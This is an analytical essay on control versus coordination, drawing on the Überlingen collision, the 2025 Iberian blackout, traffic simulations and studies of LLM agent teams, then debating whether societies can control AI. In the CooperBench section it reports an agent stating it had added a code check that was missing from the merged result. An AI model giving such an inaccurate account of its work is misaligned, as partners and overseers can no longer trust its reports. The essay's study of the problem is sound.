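At 21:33:24 an alarm went off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe. The controllers there tried 11 times to telephone Zurich. The rules did not allow them to act outside their own area without first consulting the controller in charge. Zurich would have had to order a descent by 21:33:49 to preserve the required distance between the aircraft. The last 50 seconds went as follows:

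| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend 1,000 feet quickly |
| 21:34:56 | As the Tupolev starts down, its TCAS commands a climb. The Boeing's TCAS commands a descent, and its captain complies |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the command to climb. The instructor in charge replies that the controller is guiding them down |
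| 21:35:03 | The controller, who has received no answer, repeats his instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's TCAS commands a faster descent, and the captain complies |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller has turned back to the Airbus and misses the message |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's TCAS commands a faster climb. The copilot points this out, but the descent continues |
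| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller's instructions or the TCAS commands alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. According to a simulation that the Swiss authorities cited, the first TCAS commands would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

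No commonly known rule established whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement". One of its technical annexes warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a TCAS command, but BFU thought such an instruction didn't belong there. The Tupolev's manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS. The Boeing's operator based its training on an American circular that was unambiguous. The two crews therefore had different expectations, and neither could predict what the other would do. The only person in the Tupolev who questioned the descent was a copilot with no official function on that flight.

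Common ground had also failed, because the controller did not know that the Boeing was descending too. When he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem. The Boeing's captain, flying alone while his copilot returned from the lavatory, could not report the descent at once because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. The report went out 23 seconds after the TCAS command.

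Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless this is too dangerous. ICAO has since adopted that rule, which gives priority to the source with the better information at that moment. TCAS recalculates the time to the closest approach every second, whereas the controller's radar picture took 12 seconds to refresh. In Thompson's terms, a standard replaced mutual adjustment in a situation that left no time for it. The two TCAS units still have to coordinate which aircraft climbs, so the remedy combines a strict rule for pilots with coordination between machines.

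A rule helps only if people follow it. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew had first followed TCAS, then obeyed the controller, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. BFU had also recommended sending TCAS commands to controllers automatically, which would reduce the risk of controllers contradicting them.

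### The Iberian blackout

At Überlingen, two people could in principle have cleared up the contradiction in one sentence. People had no such chance during the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, because its decisive phase lasted little more than a minute and consisted almost entirely of automatic reactions.

The problem was voltage. Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Voltage also rises when lines carry less load. Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place, so generators have no common signal to respond to.

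ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents the official findings of 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds details from the full text. Together they show how Spain had divided up the task:

| Party | Its part in voltage control | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Switched reactors, devices that absorb reactive power | Staff switched them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32 |
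| Conventional power plants | Had to supply or absorb set amounts of reactive power | Several large ones met their target less than 75% of the time, with no financial penalty |
| Large wind and solar plants | Absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output | They absorbed less whenever their output fell, even if the voltage was too high |
| Owners of power plants | Set the voltage at which a plant disconnects to protect itself | Some plants disconnected below the required threshold or without the delay that would let a brief peak pass |
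| Households with solar panels | None | Many small systems shut down as the voltage rose, and operators could neither see nor control them |

Between 12:03 and 12:22 the grid went through two episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between regions. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, and it worked. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, describes one of its measures, holding the power on a direct-current link to France constant, as highly effective. But reducing exports and reconnecting lines also raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica had also disconnected some reactors because the voltage had been low during the oscillations. The two operators had done well by the standard that Weyer and colleagues set for coordination, agreement on joint measures, but they had also left the Spanish grid more vulnerable to excessive voltage.

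From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and absorbed less reactive power as a result. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in several regions over the next two seconds. With each loss, less reactive power was absorbed, which raised the voltage and triggered further disconnections. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:24 all their links to France were down.

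Emergency systems then cut off customers automatically, as designed. But their designers had prepared for too little generation and a falling frequency. Cutting off customers does not lower an excessive voltage, and may raise it by reducing the load on the lines.

Many of the failures came from rules that did not fit together. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A plant could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect at a voltage that the operator was allowed to reach. Wind and solar plants also followed their rules. Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy point out that renewables were not legally allowed to help control voltage at the time. Spain changed this rule on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

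Other parties did not do what they were supposed to. Balkan Green Energy News reports that a Spanish government committee found some plants even produced reactive power when the operator needed them to absorb it. The operator couldn't easily detect this because it had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power it needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine. The operator depended on partners whose behaviour it could not predict, and the rules did little to hold them accountable.

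In the Iberian blackout, how power plants controlled voltage mattered more than whether they burned gas or used sunlight. Some commentators blamed the share of renewables or the lack of heavy rotating machines, whose inertia slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* rejects both explanations and quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept the grid synchronised.

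ENTSO-E calls for stronger coordination between generators and grid operators, yet Weyer and colleagues would class most of its specific remedies as control rather than coordination. It recommends that operators automate the reactors, check generators' protection settings and keep the voltage below 420 kilovolts. It also recommends that generators respond to the voltage itself wherever possible, which would let them adjust to one another without exchanging messages, much as droop does for frequency. People need to agree on such settings, or a regulator has to impose them, well before the voltage starts to rise. The blackout is good evidence that separate controllers need compatible rules, but only weak evidence that they need to negotiate them.

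### What coordination costs

Mutual adjustment takes time, and there can be very little of it. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the first TCAS command and the collision, and spent several of them working out whom to obey. The Spanish operator lacked the time to decide which reactors to reconnect and then switch them by hand. Partners can save time in an emergency by preparing for it, but preparation also takes resources. None of the Tupolev's crew had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, because their company had no simulator with the system. After the blackout, the expert panel recommended that grid operators and major users hold joint training in power restoration at least every three years.

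The number of messages can also grow much faster than the number of partners. If everyone has to keep in touch with everyone else, 5 partners have 10 links between them and 50 partners have 1,225. Routing all messages through one person reduces the 1,225 links to 49, but that person becomes a bottleneck. The Zurich controller was in this position, handling two workstations and two frequencies with a broken telephone line. Three more colleagues were in the control room to support him or the technicians, but he did not ask them for help because he did not know what their tasks were.

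Messages that do get through may be ambiguous or wrong. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to "expedite" their descent, and BFU thinks "immediately" would have conveyed the danger better. He then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was to their left, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky. An ambiguous rule can be worse than an ambiguous message, since nobody may notice the ambiguity until two people act on different readings. The Tupolev's manual listed the response to a climb command under "recommendation to the crew", but elsewhere forbade them to do the opposite.

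Finally, when several parties' actions together cause an outcome, the parties can argue for years about who was responsible. Russia disputed the German findings on the Überlingen collision, arguing that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend and could have avoided the collision. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, thought the findings put too much weight on individuals and too little on the Swiss air navigation company.

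In June 2025, a Spanish government inquiry blamed the 28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal on errors at conventional power plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* reports that one plant in Andalusia had dropped out of the schedule the evening before and another had replaced it overnight. Red Eléctrica maintained that the plants it had scheduled were sufficient to control the voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists an expert from Red Eléctrica and experts from the Spanish regulator among the members of the panel that investigated the blackout. The panel's 472-page report explained the causes but left liability to the national authorities.

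## Control and coordination compared in simulations and teams of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a simulation to compare different forms of control and coordination in the same system, which they can't do with a real accident or blackout. Sociologists in Dortmund have done this with traffic, and computer scientists now give the same task to teams of AI agents with and without a leader. Central control did better than expected in the traffic simulations, while the results for AI teams depend mostly on the task.

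### Traffic around a football stadium

Many researchers had expected self-organised coordination to beat top-down intervention in complex systems. Adelt, Weyer and Fink (2014), in *Steuerung komplexer Systeme*, tested this expectation in a simulation of the roads around Dortmund's football stadium. In each run, about 6,750 cars arrive for a match and look for a space in one of several car parks. Staff in the city's traffic control room told the researchers how real drivers behave, which led to four types:

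- **Obedient drivers** follow the signs. Many are visitors who don't know the area.
- **Thinkers** work out a route from what they see on the road and ignore recommendations.
- **Obedient thinkers** use both the signs and their own observations.
- **Stubborn drivers** know the area and change their plan only if a road is closed or a car park is full.

In the mix that the staff considered realistic, 47% of drivers were stubborn and 24% belonged to the two types that pay attention to recommendations. The share belonging to those two types was 71% in a more receptive mix and 20% in a more stubborn one.

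The control room had three modes. In coordination mode it only watched, and a driver who found a car park full tried the next one. In soft control, signs recommended routes to car parks with free spaces. In hard control, the control room could also close roads, though drivers still chose among the open ones. Adelt, Weyer and Fink ran every combination of mode and driver mix 500 times.

Three of the five indicators describe the whole system: the time until every car has parked, the average speed, and how much the speed at bottlenecks fluctuates from minute to minute. The fluctuation measure uses logarithms, so that halving the speed counts as much as doubling it. Traffic that crawled steadily would score well on this measure, which is one reason to measure average speed too. The other two describe the drivers: their average journey time and the share who reach one of their three preferred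 car parks. The table gives averages over the three mixes. Except in the last row, only the ratios between the columns matter.

| Indicator | Coordination | Soft control | Hard control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until all cars have parked | 14,064 | 13,098 | 13,695 |
| Average speed | 11.1 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Fluctuation in speed | 10.3 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Average journey time | 795 | 578 | 453 |
| Drivers who reach a preferred car park | 71.4% | 70.0% | 73.1% |

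Both kinds of control did better than coordination on the first four indicators, and the last one hardly differed. Control helped the drivers as well as the operator, since journeys took 76% longer when the control room only watched than when it could close roads.

Whether soft or hard control worked better depended on the drivers. With the receptive mix, signs alone reduced the fluctuation to 5.8, compared with 9.3 when the control room could also close roads. With the realistic mix, signs alone did not reduce the fluctuation, while closures lowered it from about 10 to 8. Under soft control, journeys took longer when every driver was obedient than with the receptive mix, perhaps because a recommendation that everyone follows only moves the jam elsewhere.

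Adelt, Weyer and Fink slightly overstate the case for soft control. They write that signs combined with receptive drivers gave the best value on every indicator, but according to their own figures, the same drivers had shorter journeys under hard control (431 against 467). With the most stubborn drivers, however, the last car took slightly longer to park under hard control than with no intervention.

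They suggest that control worked better because a system under heavy load needs an overview, which only the control room had. This is plausible, but the experiment may have measured the value of information more than the value of control. Drivers in the coordination mode could not know that a car park was full until they got there, and a phone app that listed free spaces could have told them without anyone directing them. The Dortmund group later gave simulated drivers real-time information in *Echtzeitsteuerung komplexer Systeme* (Konrad, Weyer and colleagues, 2020), as part of a coordinated form of traffic control. A navigation company, a federal road institute and public transport operators had all favoured this form in interviews.

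### Road pricing and car bans

Adelt and colleagues used their 2018 simulation, SimCo, to study a more political question, how a city can get people out of their cars. Its operator program can raise the price of driving or ban cars when a street nears its limits for crowding or pollution. The researchers compared four conditions: no intervention, pricing alone, bans alone, and both together.

The simulated residents travel to work, to the shops and home. At each junction they compare the available routes and means of transport. For each option, the model multiplies how much the resident cares about each goal, such as travelling fast or cheaply, by the probability that the option will achieve it, and adds up the products. The resident usually takes the option with the highest total. The preferences came from a survey of 506 people. At first far too many simulated residents cycled, so the researchers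 added a habitual preference for particular means of transport.

| Result | No intervention | Pricing | Bans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips by car | 62% | 37% | 52% | 39% |
| Trips by bicycle | 32% | 46% | 41% | 50% |
| Trips by public transport | 6% | 16% | 6% | 11% |
| Long-term emissions, as a share of the limit | 33% | 25% | 29% | 25% |

Pricing alone did about as well as pricing and bans together, and clearly better than bans alone. After a ban ended, residents went back to their cars. Adelt and colleagues conclude that soft control is the most effective mode and that this confirms the stadium study, although that study had left open the choice between soft and hard control.

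Pricing reduced car use partly because the model removed the most determined drivers, a mechanism that no city has. When residents run out of money, the model replaces each of them with a copy of a randomly chosen remaining resident. After about 1,000 steps, or a week of simulated time, people who insisted on driving at any price began to run out of money, and copies of more flexible residents took their place. Adelt and colleagues acknowledge that social acceptance might be a problem.

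The name "self-coordination" for the condition without intervention is misleading. The residents react to one another, for example by avoiding a crowded street, but they can't communicate directly, let alone negotiate a solution that everyone can accept. The simulation therefore compares intervening with doing nothing, and provides little evidence of how a negotiated transport policy would perform.

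It also measures success by the operator's goal of less driving and less pollution. Adelt and colleagues "simply took for granted" that this goal was legitimate, but a resident who had to give up a car might call the same result a failure. This objection applies less to the stadium study, where control also shortened the drivers' own journeys.

### AI teams with and without a leader

AI agents built on language models can send each other messages, so they can adjust to one another in ways that the simulated drivers could not. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task, checks the results and combines them, and the other agents communicate only with it. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus.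 Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also talk to each other.

Kim and colleagues tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a team had to pay for its discussions by thinking less about the task. These are the success rates on five of the six sets:

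| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Whether a task could be divided mattered much more than who was in charge. In financial analysis, three agents could separately study news about a company, its official filings and its operations before the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a wall looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, but only the crafting was necessary, and the messages between agents used up the budget.

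Kim and colleagues report average success rates of 47.7% for decentralised teams, 46.6% for single agents and 46.3% for centralised teams. These differences are too small to show which arrangement is best. Independent agents did much worse, at 37.0%, so some form of checking or discussion helps a team. The best-supported pattern in the data is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks.

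Kim and colleagues calculate that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. This difference is weaker evidence for central control than it seems, because the researchers were estimating how much extra work coordination failures cause, using records of the agents' activity. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The amplification factor also didn't help to explain performance once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency.

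The hybrid team is relevant to the claim that control works only together with coordination, because it had both a leader and direct contact between members. It succeeded in 45.2% of cases, slightly less often than either the centralised or the decentralised team, and needed about six times as many turns as a single agent. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents were also more common, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised and 3.2% in decentralised teams. Adding coordination to control can therefore make a team worse if the members spend their effort on keeping each other informed.

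Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, explain the importance of the task with Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that run on several processors. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, s workers can speed it up by at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five agents can therefore finish at most 3.6 times faster if 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times faster if 20% is. In coding tasks with teams of up to five agents, tasks with more parallel work sped up more, and the gains mostly stayed below the limit. The same theory predicts a trade-off in how work is assigned. A leader who assigns all the work in advance prevents conflicts, but one slow member can then hold up the whole team. If the agents pick their own tasks, others can take over from a slow member, but they send more messages and sometimes overwrite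 each other's work.

### Why pairs of agents fail

The agents in Kim and colleagues' study mostly worked on a shared problem. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with separate jobs that affect each other. In each of 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same software. They work on separate copies and can't see each other's code, but they can send messages at any time. A program then merges their changes and tests both features. Experienced programmers had written a joint solution for every set of features, so the features were always compatible.

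Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to build both features succeeded about twice as often. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. Messages reduced conflicting edits, especially if an agent began by announcing a plan, in which case conflicts occurred 29.4% of the time instead of 51.5%. But pairs that could send messages did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not. They often agreed on who would edit which lines without discussing what the code should do. In one case, two agents carefully divided up the lines but never settled which values their code should use.

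Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and put them into three groups:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it had heard nothing.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one said that it had added a check at particular lines, but the check was missing from the merged code, and its partner had no way to find out in time.
- In 26%, the communication itself broke down, often because a question received no answer.

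These failures closely match failures to meet the requirements for joint activity that Klein, Woods and colleagues had identified in human cases, such as common ground and mutual predictability. In the successful pairs, one partner made a promise specific enough to rely on, by naming exact lines or offering a choice between two complete plans, and the other confirmed.

Khatua and colleagues contrast the agents with human teams, where they say adding members usually raises productivity. But they did not test any human teams, and software engineers have long doubted that claim. Mieczkowski and colleagues quote Fred Brooks's remark that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Two human programmers who could not see each other's code might also do worse than one.

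### Authority, fixed rules and bad connections

Comparisons of whole teams change many things at once, so it is hard to tell what a leader's authority contributes. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, isolated this effect by changing a single rule. Five agents, including a manager, wrote two market reports on each of 43 laptops. For one report, the manager could send work back for revision up to twice, and for the other it could only comment.

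Teams whose manager could not demand changes wrote reports that were slightly more useful (4.72 against 4.62 on a scale from 1 to 5) and clearer. The first drafts in both versions were about equally good, and the difference arose during revision. Reports from teams whose manager could demand changes contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could", and these teams used about 50% more computing. The manager could not punish anyone, so the writers were responding only to the wording of its instructions.

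Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when the manager can only give opinions. Their experiment supports only the claim about harm. The manager could verify the technical specifications, but both kinds of team already got nearly all of them right, so authority had little room to improve them. Language models scored the reports for usefulness and clarity, and their ratings may differ from a human buyer's. In the team without authority, the manager still passed the work along in a fixed order, so the members were not really coordinating as equals.

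Having agents work in a fixed order may help. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran 25,000 tasks with teams of 4 to 256 agents. The best arrangement set the order in which the agents worked but let each choose its own role. It did 14% better than central coordination and 44% better than full autonomy, but less capable models did better with a rigid structure.

Combining control with coordination seems to have worked here, whereas it seemed to fail in Kim and colleagues' hybrid team. A likely reason is the extra communication in the hybrid team, whose members talked to each other as well as to the leader. A fixed order, like a generator's droop setting, requires no conversation.

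A rule of this kind also helped in an experiment with unreliable communication. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated a defended area that AI-controlled intruders tried to enter. 32% of them got through when a central commander directed the defenders, 29% when the defenders acted independently, and 15% when they bid for tasks in an auction. Lost messages, false reports and short radio range each raised the share that got through by 10 to 18 percentage points under the commander, but by at most 5 under the auction. A separate protocol resolved conflicts between bids, so the auction team did not rely on discussion alone to reach agreement. Giving a cheap language model more influence over the bid calculations raised the share of intruders that got through by 38 percentage points.

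A central planner can also make mistakes when its connections work. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a central planner that misjudged its team's progress and left every robot idle while an object was still missing. A decentralised team in the same study also coped better as the number of robots grew. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) reports that even a single agent with everyone's observations could do worse than agents who had to talk to each other, apparently because it skipped the discussion. This mainly affected two of the four models, so a better model may not need the discussion.

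Most of these teams are neither purely centralised nor purely decentralised. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats the two as ends of a scale and varies how many decisions the other agents may take. This approach matches Weyer and colleagues' view of control and coordination, and seems more useful than asking which is better. A designer can centralise the decisions that need an overview and leave the rest to the agents with the relevant information.

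### From drivers and agents to societies

The results apply most directly to the teams of AI agents that companies already use. Even there, the success rates are probably out of date, because stronger models have replaced the ones Kim, Khatua and their colleagues tested. The task's influence should last longer, since a better model doesn't make a sequential task divisible.

Drawing conclusions about societies is much harder. All the agents in a team work towards a goal the researchers chose, and a test or score shows whether they reached it. In a city, drivers, cyclists and shop owners disagree about what the streets are for. Coordination, as Weyer and colleagues define it, is supposed to find a solution that all of them can accept, and a software test can't measure that.

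AI agents in these experiments also have no jobs to lose and no reason to resent their manager. Employees at the Millstone nuclear plant could keep a problem to themselves when they feared retaliation, and voters can remove a council that introduces a toll. Experiments without such reactions probably make central control look easier than it is among people. They may also make coordination look too easy, because nobody bargains for private advantage.

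The experiments also can't show that real people would respond to prices and signs as the simulated drivers do, because the researchers programmed those responses. Data from surveys and control-room staff make the assumptions more realistic, but Adelt, Weyer and Fink leave open how far their results apply beyond the stadium.

Such experiments are more useful for testing general arguments. The Dortmund simulations had thousands of parts that react to one another, and control still worked, so these features alone do not make a system uncontrollable. Anyone who thinks a real society cannot be controlled therefore has to name something the simulations lack, such as people's ability to see through an intervention and organise against it.

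The experiments with AI teams measure how well a team performs, not whether a person could understand what it is doing or stop it. Even the leader of a centralised team is an AI agent, so the results do not show whether people can control AI. A company might reasonably choose a slightly less successful team if its staff could supervise it more easily.

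## The argument for integrating AI instead of controlling it

Since the 1980s, sociologists have argued about how far governments can steer a society whose members may resist. In a related argument, Andréa Belliger and David Krieger, of an institute for communication and leadership in Lucerne, say societies should integrate AI instead of trying to control it. They propose doing this through compromise and shared procedures, much as societies integrate people with different values.

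### Luhmann's doubts about steering

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) described modern society as a set of specialised systems, such as the economy, law, politics and science, with none in charge of the others. Each consists of communication and has its own basic distinction. In law, the distinction is whether something is legal, in the economy whether someone pays, and in politics who has power. Luhmann called these systems autopoietic, a term from biology for systems that produce and maintain themselves through their own operations. In the economy, for example, payments make further payments possible.

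An outside event can disturb such a system, but how the system responds depends on its own distinction. Luhmann called the disturbance an irritation. *Irritation Design* (Mölders 2021) recounts Luhmann's example of environmental problems, to which politicians respond with rhetoric, businesses with higher prices, and scientists with research projects that reveal how much they still don't know.

A government that wants cleaner factories can ban a substance or tax it, but to a company the tax is just another cost. If clean production is profitable, companies will switch to it, and both they and the government can call the result a success. If it isn't, some companies may go bankrupt, which the government didn't intend. Luhmann concluded that politicians can change how attractive options are to businesses, but can't make businesses pursue political aims.

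Luhmann could be rude about attempts to steer society. In *Politische Steuerung*, Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) recall that he compared economic policy to a rain dance and the welfare state to an attempt to inflate cows to get more milk. He was more careful in an essay whose title also begins with *Politische Steuerung* (2020), reprinted after his death. There he says that definitely no one can steer a society, but adds that this answer only shows that the question is wrongly posed.

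### Willke's context control

The sociologist Helmut Willke accepted much of this theory but, as Weyer and colleagues point out, still thought societies were controllable to some degree. In *Formas de autoorientación de la sociedad* (Willke, 2016), a translation of a text from 1993, he describes a dilemma in which specialised systems increasingly depend on one another, yet each follows its own logic more and more closely, so they do one another a great deal of harm without noticing. Willke doesn't think a hierarchy can solve this, because every system is indispensable and none has a claim to be on top. He prefers the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's principle that whoever has the best information in a given situation should direct the others. High-reliability organisations do something similar when they let the expert decide in an emergency.

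Willke's own proposal includes context control, which means influencing a self-governing system by changing its conditions instead of commanding it. The hope is that the system will then limit itself. For this it needs what Willke calls reflection, the ability to consider its effects on others and choose options they can live with. His example is trade unions and employers. Each side could try to get as much as possible out of this year's negotiations, but both know they will meet again, so each has a reason to consider the other's position.

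Willke adds that organisations have no incentive to work towards an agreement unless they are in an uncomfortable position themselves. A crisis, a strike or a tax may put them in one. A government that imposes a tax for this purpose exercises control as Weyer and colleagues define it, much like the operator that raises road prices in the SimCo model. Context control is therefore better understood as a restrained form of control than as an alternative to it.

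### The reply of Mayntz and Scharpf

Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf spent decades studying why some government programmes work and others fail. In a 2004 lecture, given when they received a prize in Luhmann's memory, they said they could have answered his doubts about political steering by pointing out that they had seen it done.

Some of the programmes Mayntz and Scharpf had studied achieved their aims, while others went off course or failed completely. During the 1970s, when many economies had stagnation and inflation at once, some countries kept full employment with fairly stable prices and others had mass unemployment and soaring inflation. Mayntz and Scharpf say that Luhmann could treat the successes as chance variation, whereas they looked for the conditions that made success possible. They found these in political institutions and in what particular actors wanted and were able to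 do. Identifiable actors were often responsible for failures too. German health care was hard to reform mainly because organised groups opposed reform, and less because doctors and politicians could not understand each other.

Mayntz and Scharpf also doubt that one system can only irritate another. Before many governments turned to free-market policies, economists had explained the new theories to politicians, sometimes in person. A group from Oxford held a seminar for British prime minister James Callaghan's cabinet. Economists also took jobs in finance ministries and central banks.

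Mayntz and Scharpf concede that governments had less influence over their national economies in 2004 than three decades earlier. But they attribute this to political decisions, above all the removal of controls on moving capital abroad, which allowed investors to leave a country whose policies they disliked. International trade and investment peaked just before the First World War and did not return to that level until the late 1980s, because governments had sealed off their economies and reopened them slowly. A closure that simply becomes stronger as society becomes more specialised does not easily explain this history. Mayntz and Scharpf compare a government to a yacht with an unreliable compass in changing winds, which has no guaranteed time of arrival but is still very different from a drifting raft.

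Their evidence refutes the claim that steering never works, though it doesn't show how often it works. Mayntz herself became more doubtful, and she ends her handbook chapter (Mayntz, in *Steering*) by calling it an illusion that anyone can forcefully guide a process to a defined end in today's complex world. But she also explains that states usually keep the right to intervene when a self-governing sector fails, and that the threat of intervention makes quarrelling groups more willing to compromise. Political scientists call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy". If they are right, even negotiated solutions often depend on someone having the power to impose one.

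### The case for integration

Belliger and Krieger take from Luhmann the idea that democracies make decisions legitimate through procedures, without needing a shared morality. They reject his picture of separate systems, however, and follow the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who described society as networks in which both people and things act. Together with Krieger (2026), their paper makes roughly this argument:

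1. AI is a network of people, companies, rules and machines, and can't be understood as a separate thing.
2. People can predict and control such a network only to a limited extent.
3. Substantive values, such as fairness and dignity, are too vague and contested to encode in AI.
4. Process norms, which are rules about how decisions are reached as opposed to what the outcome should be, avoid this difficulty.
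5. Societies should therefore give up the dream of control and integrate AI through process norms.

Belliger and Krieger divide the problem of aligning AI with society into three levels. The first two, technical safety and preventing people from misusing AI, treat AI as a tool, while the third, social integration, treats it as a partner with goals of its own. In 2023 they called such a partnership speculative and thought process norms were more realistic for the time being, because these don't require AI to have general intelligence. By 2026 Krieger wanted individuals to admit that AI is already a social partner.

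At the first level, Krieger concedes that technical safety is necessary but insufficient. Engineers can't prevent misuse, the concentration of power or unwanted cultural change by making a system more reliable. This view is reasonable, but it weakens his conclusion, because societies that need the first level can add integration to control but can't replace control with it.

The 2023 paper proposes five process norms and acknowledges that they are very abstract. A clinic that uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions might apply them like this:

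- **Taking account of.** The clinic looks for everyone who could affect the agent's work or be affected by it, including patients who never use the app.
- **Producing stakeholders.** Patients and pharmacists get a real say in how the agent works, instead of merely supplying it with data.
- **Prioritising, instituting and excluding.** The participants negotiate who does what. Arrangements that prove useful become fixed, and some people are left without a role in them.
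- **Localising and globalising.** The clinic concentrates on its own patients but remembers wider effects, such as the spread of bacteria that resist antibiotics.
- **Separating powers.** The company that supplies the agent does not also judge the complaints about it.

The norms also apply to themselves, so the participants can revise them if they work badly.

### Cars, brakes and type approval

Belliger and Krieger illustrate the first premise with the car. They note that accidents, congestion and pollution persist after more than a hundred years of technical progress, and infer that technology alone neither causes nor solves such problems.

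This is true but incomplete. A more reliable engine does not reduce congestion, but a car also has brakes, which its driver can use without negotiating with anyone, and in many countries an authority has to approve a new type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Seat belts protect people even in badly planned cities. Deaths per mile driven have fallen greatly since the early days of motoring, partly through better cars and partly through better roads and stricter laws. The history of the car therefore supports working on the whole network, including the machine, but gives little support for giving up control of the machine.

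A network can also have parts that someone controls. The developer of an AI model can test it, retrain it and withdraw it from sale, even though the model's effects depend on many other people. Bombaerts (2026), in *From Morality Installation in LLMs to LLMs in Morality-as-a-System*, draws a more practical conclusion from Luhmann's theory. He traces the moral behaviour of a language model in use to seven connected components:

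- the neural network
- its training data
- the methods used to align it
- the instructions it receives from the company that deploys it
- content moderation
- what happens while it runs
- the user interface

Changing one component can undo work on another. Bombaerts cites evidence that further training on as few as ten examples can weaken a model's safety training.

He therefore wants to monitor the whole arrangement continuously, including the model's internal representations, and to keep the existing alignment methods as part of it. His conceptual paper reports no experiments, but it shows that the network view is compatible with control, since more components also mean more places to intervene.

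The first premise also raises a problem of responsibility. Belliger and Krieger argue that everyone in the network shares responsibility for alignment, and that the point of prioritising is not to decide whom to hold accountable. But research on organisations has found that people who coordinate need to know who is responsible for what. If a clinic's agent renews the wrong drug, "the network" can't correct the record or compensate the patient. In a later essay, Krieger does demand accountability from institutions, which is an improvement, but it requires separating the network into distinct parties again.

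### From limited control to no control

The second premise is modest and almost certainly true, but Belliger and Krieger support it with a stronger idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. He calls a process "computationally irreducible" if no calculation can reveal its outcome faster than the process itself, so people have to live through it to find out what happens. Belliger and Krieger suggest that society is such a process, and that nobody can predict or control processes of this kind.

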